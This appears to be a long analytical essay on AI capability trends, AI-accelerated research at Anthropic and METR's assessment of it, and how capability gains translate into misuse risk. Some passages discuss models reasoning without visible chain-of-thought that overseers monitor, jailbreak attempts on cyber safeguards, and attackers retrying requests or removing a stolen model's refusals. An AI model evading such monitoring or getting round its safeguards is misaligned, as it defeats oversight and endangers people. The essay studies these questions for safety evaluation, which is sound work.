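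METR's time horizon couldn't resolve the question because Mythos Preview was beyond its reliable range. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the correlation between the two measures to estimate a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours. Starting instead from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and adding the 8.6 months of progress from the fitted slope gives 87 hours, assuming the horizon doubles every three months. Todd estimated the 80 percent horizon, where the test still has enough hard tasks, at about six hours, which again equals about six months of progress.

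### Can a test detect a break in the trend?

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this with artificial data, in which they knew when progress sped up. Their method fits two connected lines, chooses the break between them automatically, and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. With moderate noise, it detected when the pace doubled within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

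The method also raised an alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. If there were a 10 percent chance that the pace of progress had doubled, an alarm would be right only about 23 percent of the time, even if the method never missed a real change. Ho, Denain and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation. When the method is applied to the real index, the estimated increase in pace in the spring of 2024 is a factor of 1.95. This is just short of the factor of 2 needed for an alarm, so the method would have missed the main acceleration of recent years.

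Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test based on prediction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line, an exponential curve and separate lines for reasoning and other models. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added one more observation, and repeated. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Separate lines predicted best overall. In that fit, reasoning models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

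But several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well on individual measures. The curves fit past data similarly but lead to different forecasts, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break in the index at April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and the break in the time horizon at October.

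The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for it. The measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well. A developer worried about biological weapons can't assume that progress in that field sped up by the same amount.

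### Why a point is not a fixed amount of ability

These comparisons assume that a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has shown this. An IQ of 115 is higher than one of 100, but that gap isn't necessarily equal to the gap between 130 and 145. Likewise, the index ranks models fairly well, but the distances between them depend on the choice of the logistic function.

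Under the formula, a rise from 50 to 60 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as 0.41 units of capability, and a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts as 0.70. So on a test with 100 questions, one more correct answer near the top implies a larger gain than ten more in the middle. Another S-shaped function could fit the data about as well but give different gains for the same scores.

The index and the time horizon also describe nearly the same progress, though it appears as a straight line on the index and an exponential curve on the time horizon. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that index capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their formula, the horizon doubles for about every 4.5 points gained on the public scale, so 14 points a year means a doubling roughly every four months.

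Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this improvement would be larger than everything earlier AI research had achieved. *General capability* treats this as a reason not to take the horizon literally. The time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case an exponential rise in the horizon reflects steady progress in ability.

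Lewis also suggests that new tests may explain part of the 2024 acceleration. Developers introduced many benchmarks for coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning at about the time they began to train reasoning models. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The trend in METR's task set similarly steepens at about the point where models have solved the shortest tasks and move on to a different collection.

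The argument is plausible for the choice of subjects, since an index with more coding tests will favour models that are good at coding. It is weaker for sharpness, because the formula gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for differences in sharpness if the logistic function is right. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Developers adopted an important new training method in 2024, so some real acceleration seems likely, but the index may overstate it.

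Even a correct ranking can hide differences that matter for a safety test. When GPT-6 Astra led the index, it scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

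### What a straight line assumes

Someone who extends a trend by date assumes that the causes of progress will keep contributing at the same combined rate. For AI, these include growth in compute, better data, new training methods and the number of researchers. The trend line contains no information about any of these, so it will be too high if chip supplies run short and too low if developers find a new method or AI begins to speed up research.

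Trends also depend on release dates, which companies choose. If Anthropic had waited another two months to announce Mythos Preview, the same 8 points would have taken four months, and the slope would have fallen from 48 points a year to 24. Lewis imagines a company that has a much better model and can release it at once or as a hundred small upgrades. On a chart that counted new records, the small upgrades would look like a burst of progress, although the final model would be the same. Epoch AI's test for acceleration reduces this effect by filling in values for the days between releases.

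For a company's own safety rule, the important date is when the ability first exists inside the company, since staff may use a model for weeks or months before its release. A public chart can't show that date. A developer could plot its own models, including unfinished versions, by the date they first reached each score. That would remove most of the delay but still leave only a few models from which to judge a change.

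### How well have the forecasts done?

Most trend forecasts that can now be checked were too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method on data up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the hardest date to forecast from.

Their forecast from late 2025 was close in June 2026 but too low by November. They expected capability to rise by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public scale. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 161 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and about 166 for November, when the record reached 174. Even the upper end of their range, about 16 points a year, gives only 170 for November. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and refitted the scale.

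The time horizon rose above its first trend much sooner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. The table shows projections from that figure using METR's seven-month doubling time and the four-month doubling time METR had noticed in the data for 2024.

| Forecast | For | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, from the 2025 paper | June 2026 | 161 | 162.5 |
| Index, from the 2025 paper | November 2026 | 166 | 174 |
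| Index, from data to September 2026 | November 2026 | 168 | 174 |
| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | February 2026 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

On METR's private tasks alone, the last result would be about 7 hours, close to the faster trend's forecast. So the seven-month trend clearly failed, but the four-month trend may have been about right. The mistake was giving the years before 2024 as much weight as the most recent ones, though in early 2025 only a short run of data supported the faster rate.

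People who know the tests well have made the same kind of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that software engineering forecasts made on 14 January for all of 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

Researchers made an even larger error in forecasting the length of tasks that models can do without writing out any reasoning. This length matters because developers monitor written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that it would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The estimate is rough because the model was close to the limit of the test, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028.

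Forecasts that extend the latest jump have done no better. If progress had continued from Mythos Preview's score of 161 at 67.4 points a year, the best score would have been about 201 by 9 November. At 28.8 points a year it would have been 178, and at the old rate 170. The actual record was 174, between the last two. This comparison mixes Anthropic's scale with Epoch AI's, but the two differ by only about 2 points for Opus 4.6, far less than the steepest forecast's error of about 27 points.

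### Would a forecast from compute do better?

A developer can also extrapolate from the training compute it plans to use. Judging by the Llama models that Ho, Denain and colleagues studied, a developer needs, on average, about 7 times the compute to gain 8 points on the public scale, the size of the Mythos jump. The factor ranges from about 5 to 16 across the three Llama generations. These older, smaller models may be a poor guide to current ones, but the calculation shows that a larger training run could have produced such a jump without any new idea.

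For this kind of jump, training compute is a much better warning sign than the date. The developer knows how much compute a run will use before it starts, so it can schedule extra tests even if the last full round was only weeks ago. Outsiders usually can't do this, because the leading companies no longer publish their training compute and the effects of compute and time are hard to separate in past data.

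A forecast based on compute fails when the method changes. OpenAI's first reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute than ordinary ones. By the Llama estimate, that much extra compute should add less than one point to the index. But in December 2024, o1 scored about 14 points more than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in May.

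## What does a month measure once AI speeds up AI research?

Trend lines can also fail because research speeds up. AI developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and a better model helps more in building the next one. If that help is large enough, each month brings more progress than the last, and a developer that tests at fixed intervals leaves more and more improvement untested between tests. Anthropic's current policy treats such an acceleration as a danger in itself, and in November 2026 the company declared that it had met the policy's threshold for it.

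### A threshold for the pace of progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes a capability threshold for automated research. Anthropic reasons that if AI progress accelerates enough, all the other dangerous abilities in the policy could arrive very quickly. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", even if people still do much of the work.

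For an acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate. Automated research, rather than extra staff or compute, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a year at the baseline rate, with a factor of 3 from training compute and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. A year at double speed contains two years of baseline growth, so effective compute rises 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. An 18-fold rise takes about sixteen months at the baseline rate, so a company that achieved it in twelve would be only about a third faster than before.

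Forecasters use the term "progress multiplier" for how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI's help than without it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which models how AI might automate its own development, pairs a multiplier for each stage with an estimate of how long the next step would take human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 2, a step that would take people twelve months takes six.

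Even careful definitions can be misunderstood. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports expert forecasts about a threefold acceleration, which METR had defined as faster growth in effective compute, but some of the experts' written explanations suggested that they had understood it differently.

### Why faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor

Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how large the difference could be.

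Effective compute grows both because researchers improve algorithms and because the company trains on more chips. If training compute keeps growing by a factor of 3 a year, as in Anthropic's example, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27 for effective compute to grow by a factor of 81 in a year. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Cotra's assumptions give a similar result, about 2.5 to 3 times the normal pace.

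Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally. If researchers work s times as fast with the same amount of compute, algorithms then improve √s times as fast. To triple the pace of algorithmic progress, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Combining this with the equal contributions in Anthropic's example gives

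overall pace = (1 + √s) / 2,

where 1 is the baseline pace. If researchers become twice as productive, the overall pace is only 1.21, and effective compute rises about 14-fold in a year instead of 81-fold.

Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be closer to tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers can't grow fast enough to make up for this, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. She calls the estimate very uncertain.

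The equal weighting of labour and compute matters a great deal, because faster researchers would add nothing if a shortage of compute completely held research back. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the view that compute limits research, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

### The pace nobody can observe

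Anthropic compares current progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

The expected pace is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would develop models without AI. Suppose a company's index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30. If larger teams and better training methods would have raised the pace to 20 anyway, AI multiplied the pace by only 1.5. If the pace would instead have fallen to 10 because good ideas had become scarcer, AI multiplied it by 3.

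The fastest past pace is at least on record, but it depends on which years count as free of AI's help. Using it as the baseline also avoids one false alarm. A company that used the years before the 2024 acceleration instead could have announced that the pace had doubled. Epoch AI traces that doubling to reasoning models, and AI was still doing little of the research at the time.

Researchers can study AI's help on a small scale by randomly assigning tasks to developers with and without AI tools, but such comparisons have become harder. Reporting on a new round of its experiment, METR (2026) warned that the mix of participants had changed, partly because it had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It also couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but considers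 its data very weak evidence for how much.

### Asking the staff

The easiest way to estimate how much faster researchers work is to ask them. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a review that May, METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

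METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a field of research. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that, besides the survey, Anthropic's case relied on unpublished tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders couldn't check much of this other evidence.

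Anthropic ran a larger poll for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that scored about six months ahead of trend in April 2026. The 130 employees who chose to take part reported an average speed-up of nearly fourfold. Anthropic inferred a progress multiplier below 2, which is consistent with the formula above, where a fourfold speed-up gives an overall pace of 1.5.

Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic staff were working four times as fast and estimated the speed-up at about 1.75 times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wanted to know exactly what Anthropic had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering. He also urged the company to publish its own view precisely, or to leave such surveys out if it didn't think they meant much.

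An optional poll may attract the keenest users, and a few very high answers can raise the average. In an earlier Anthropic poll of heavy users, quoted by forum commenter wunan, the median speed-up was 2x but the mean was above 3x. By October 2026, the average had reached about 12x in informal emoji polls of staff on the company's chat system. METR treated those votes as very loose evidence.

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's first randomised experiment, in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff today. But the experiment is a good reason not to take their estimates at face value.

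AI can also speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. In a larger survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but may have needed only two of the charts.

### Counting the code

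Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic produces. His main figure comes from the company's essay on AI-assisted research, *When AI builds itself*, which reports that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

In the simplest version of Kwa's model, published by METR (2026), researchers spent half their time coding before AI began to help, and AI doesn't help with the other half. The model again uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, with code and other work as the two inputs, so eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

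The productivity gain is fairly close to 2.8 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers can produce 8 times as much code only because coding has become extremely fast, which leaves them more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller gain in speed produces the same amount of code.

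The quality of the code is a bigger problem for the model. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes code at Anthropic 1.83 times as long, near the middle of that range, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and researchers are only about 2.1 times as productive. Staff may also now write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's overall estimate, which counted only help from coding agents, was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues thought he had inferred too much from one measure.

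The table applies the formula for overall pace to these figures. It doesn't account for easy ideas becoming scarcer, so the true pace would be lower in every row.

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up | Overall pace | Baseline progress in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, on Mythos Preview | 1.75 | 1.16 | 7.0 months |
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8 | 1.34 | 8.0 months |
| Anthropic's poll of 130 staff | 4 | 1.5 | 9.0 months |
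| Speed-up needed for a doubling | 9 | 2 | 12.0 months |
| October's emoji polls | 12 | 2.2 | 13.4 months |

Cotra notes that the October figure is close to the tenfold speed-up she thinks is needed to double progress. But emoji votes are poor evidence, so the agreement adds little support for her estimate.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the data covered benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which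 it used mostly to analyse the data.

METR also saw scores for unreleased models, but it did not request or receive access to those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided which non-public information could appear in the published version.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program or another AI model can grade. The evaluators didn't all agree, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

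The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did during the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment in which METR judged the company's benchmark gains over the past year comparable to those of the two years before.

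For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date on which most employees gained access. That date is much closer than a public launch to the one that matters for a safety rule. In April, it was unclear whether Mythos Preview reflected a change in Anthropic's pace or a jump by a single model. The newer internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely.

It may have been some of both. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits the scores quite well. That pace is still a substantial acceleration, though less than a doubling.

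METR's result also depends on choices in the analysis. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore much stronger evidence for an acceleration than for a factor of 2. METR also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish.

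### Did Anthropic speed up, or catch up?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to a factor of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still active in late 2026. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, in which case AI's help with the research would explain much less of the doubling.

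The timing fits this explanation well, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But METR judges that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Because METR couldn't publish its main reasons for crediting AI, outsiders can't tell how well those reasons answer nostalgebraist's objection.

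In the interviews, one researcher said that AI had made it practical to try many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

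Suppose the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.2 times its old level, so the progress multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This would meet the policy's requirement to double Anthropic's past pace, but not its requirement to double the pace Anthropic could expect without AI. The multiplier could also be higher, because staff already had some help from AI during the comparison period. METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether both requirements have been met.

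### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers accelerate. METR could say where the removals affected its conclusions and describe the missing material in general terms. The missing material included important intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

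Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research by an amount that was hard to determine. A detailed account of what speeds up Anthropic's research would probably be useful to competitors, but it would also let outsiders check whether AI is the cause, which is one of the policy's conditions.

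Bot Mutiny reports two further limits on the assessment. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. METR disclosed both, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

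The missing evidence matters most for forecasts. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop a further acceleration over the coming year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers this finding significant despite the assessment's limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also accepts it but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

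### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

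METR thought "about 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

Other estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in the late-September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a report on a smaller Claude model, and then to METR's 1.9. Some experts had expected much less, including Greenblatt, who had forecast an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

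In a stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote on 6 November that the company seemed to have crossed it already. In another filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company was relying on its general pace of progress and its expectations for models still to come, not on evidence from the models it already had.

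A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The policy allows a declaration based on expectations, which makes sense because a company needs several new models before it can measure a change of pace. By then it may have been moving at the faster pace for months. Acting on a forecast gives it more time to strengthen its safeguards. But outsiders can't check the forecast without the data behind it, much of which Anthropic keeps private.

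It is also unclear which models the declaration covers. The policy requires Anthropic to arrange a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Reviewers would see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. But a rate of progress describes a company rather than any one model. If only future models count, the declaration doesn't by itself require such a review for Mythos 5.2.

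### A year of progress in six months

At twice the baseline pace, six months would bring as much progress as a year at the baseline pace. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would rise 9-fold in six months instead of 3-fold. A fourfold rise, which once made a new round of tests due, would take less than four months instead of between seven and eight. The trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, so a model at the end of a six-month interval could score 14 or 15 points higher than the one tested at the start, compared with about 8 points higher at the earlier pace.

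With METR's wider range, a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, six months bring between about 8 and 18 months of progress at the baseline rate. These figures apply only to well-specified tasks, and nobody has shown that progress on dangerous abilities in a field such as biology has sped up as much.

A testing schedule doesn't depend on whether the extra progress came from AI, new staff or a late start on reasoning training, but the cause does affect how long the faster pace will last. If Anthropic was mostly catching up with OpenAI, its pace may level off, and the next six months will again bring about a year of baseline progress. If AI's help is the main cause and keeps growing, the next six months will bring more than that.

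## Would a good measure of capability also measure risk?

A developer with a perfect measure of capability would know how much a model had improved since its last test, but not how much more harm to expect. Someone who wants to use the model to cause harm needs access to it, a way around its safeguards, and whatever else the plan requires, such as money, materials or practical skill. A small improvement may supply what that person lacks, even if much larger ones before it did not.

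### Equal gains, unequal steps

The effect can be uneven even when capability grows at a constant rate. As an invented example, suppose a model's chance p of completing a harmful task follows the S-shaped logistic curve. Its progress is then easiest to express in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when the chance is one half. Suppose the model's log-odds start at −5 and rise by two every half-year.

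| Time | Log-odds | Chance of success | Rise in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5 | 0.7% | – |
| 6 months | −3 | 4.7% | 4 points |
| 12 months | −1 | 27% | 22 points |
| 18 months | 1 | 73% | 46 points |

Capability rises by the same amount each half-year, but the success rate rises about eleven times as much in the third half-year as in the first. Early tests also give little warning. A tester who ran the task twelve times at the six-month mark would have a 56 percent chance of seeing no successes, yet a year later the model would succeed in nearly three out of four attempts.

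The half-year in which risk rises most depends on the attacker. For someone who gets one attempt, the chance of success rises most in the third half-year. Someone who can freely make fifty independent attempts has a 29 percent chance of at least one success at the start and a 91 percent chance after six months, so most of the increase in risk comes in the first half-year.

Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. If all the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model with a 93 percent chance of completing each step would finish the attack 10 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would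 finish 72 percent of the time. But a model that could not do one of the steps would never finish, however much it improved at the other 31.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology provides the best-documented case of high test scores that brought little practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. About half the participants could use only the ordinary internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

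The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core set that models the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent).

The trial had too few successes to show that the models were useless. Its result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Their other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely,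 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

They suggest that the written tests overstate the benefit because experts wrote the questions. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. The models often gave incorrect answers on one of the core tasks. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Much of the difficulty seems to have been in practical skills that people learn by watching, which a model with a higher score on a written test might not have taught them.

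The trial may overstate the danger because the organisers provided a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It may also understate the danger, because the participants were novices, GPT-5 became available to them only two weeks before the end, and the top score on Epoch AI's index has since risen 24 points above GPT-5's. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His statement is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds.

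### From no successes to nothing but successes

In cybersecurity, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was abrupt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the latter's twelfth run.

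The network was a harder target than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and the testers had not planted a way in. But AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore show what the models can do against an undefended system, which is more than most members of the public could get them to do against a defended one.

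A switch from no successes to all successes doesn't require an enormous gain in ability. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 22 percent and still left a 5 percent chance of twelve failures. By the same standard, GPT-6 Astra's true rate could have been as low as 76 percent. Those rates differ by about 2.4 units of log-odds, slightly more than half a year's progress in the invented example. The real gap may be much larger, but we can't tell from the counts alone.

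Another evaluator saw a less dramatic change between the same two models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company reports results on challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
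| Elite | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

The gain in log-odds on easy challenges is more than twice the gain on medium or hard ones, and the elite challenges show none. The gains would be about the same if one general improvement explained all these results and every group of tasks responded to it equally. A developer would conclude that the danger had gone from negligible to severe if it used only AISI's network, but would see no change if it used only the elite challenges.

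### Safeguards can reverse the comparison

Both the biology trial and the cyber tests measured models without their usual safeguards. In normal use, these safeguards block some of the help a model could give, and they may improve along with the model. OpenAI reports that on its own set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

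On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. To estimate roughly what this could mean for an attacker, we can assume that one accepted request is enough to get the model to attempt an attack, that repeated requests are independent, and that the attempt then succeeds at the benchmark rate.

| Attacker | Chance of success with GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of success with GPT-6 Astra |
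|---|---|---|
| Makes one request | 11% | 5% |
| Makes up to ten requests | 27% | 35% |
| Has a copy without safeguards | 27% | 59% |

The stronger model is less dangerous than the weaker one if the attacker is casual, but more dangerous if the attacker is persistent. If someone steals the model and removes its refusals, the danger rises with capability. The assumptions are too simple for a forecast, since a real attack may need hundreds of accepted requests and a developer may ban the account after the third. Even so, a score for capability alone could not rank these two models by risk, because the ranking depends on the attacker.

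Risk can also rise while capability stays the same. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic then gave a worse rating to the risk that its models would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons. The gap did not make the models more capable, so a developer that retested them on schedule would have got the same scores and missed the change in risk.

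### When the risk is low because the model is weak

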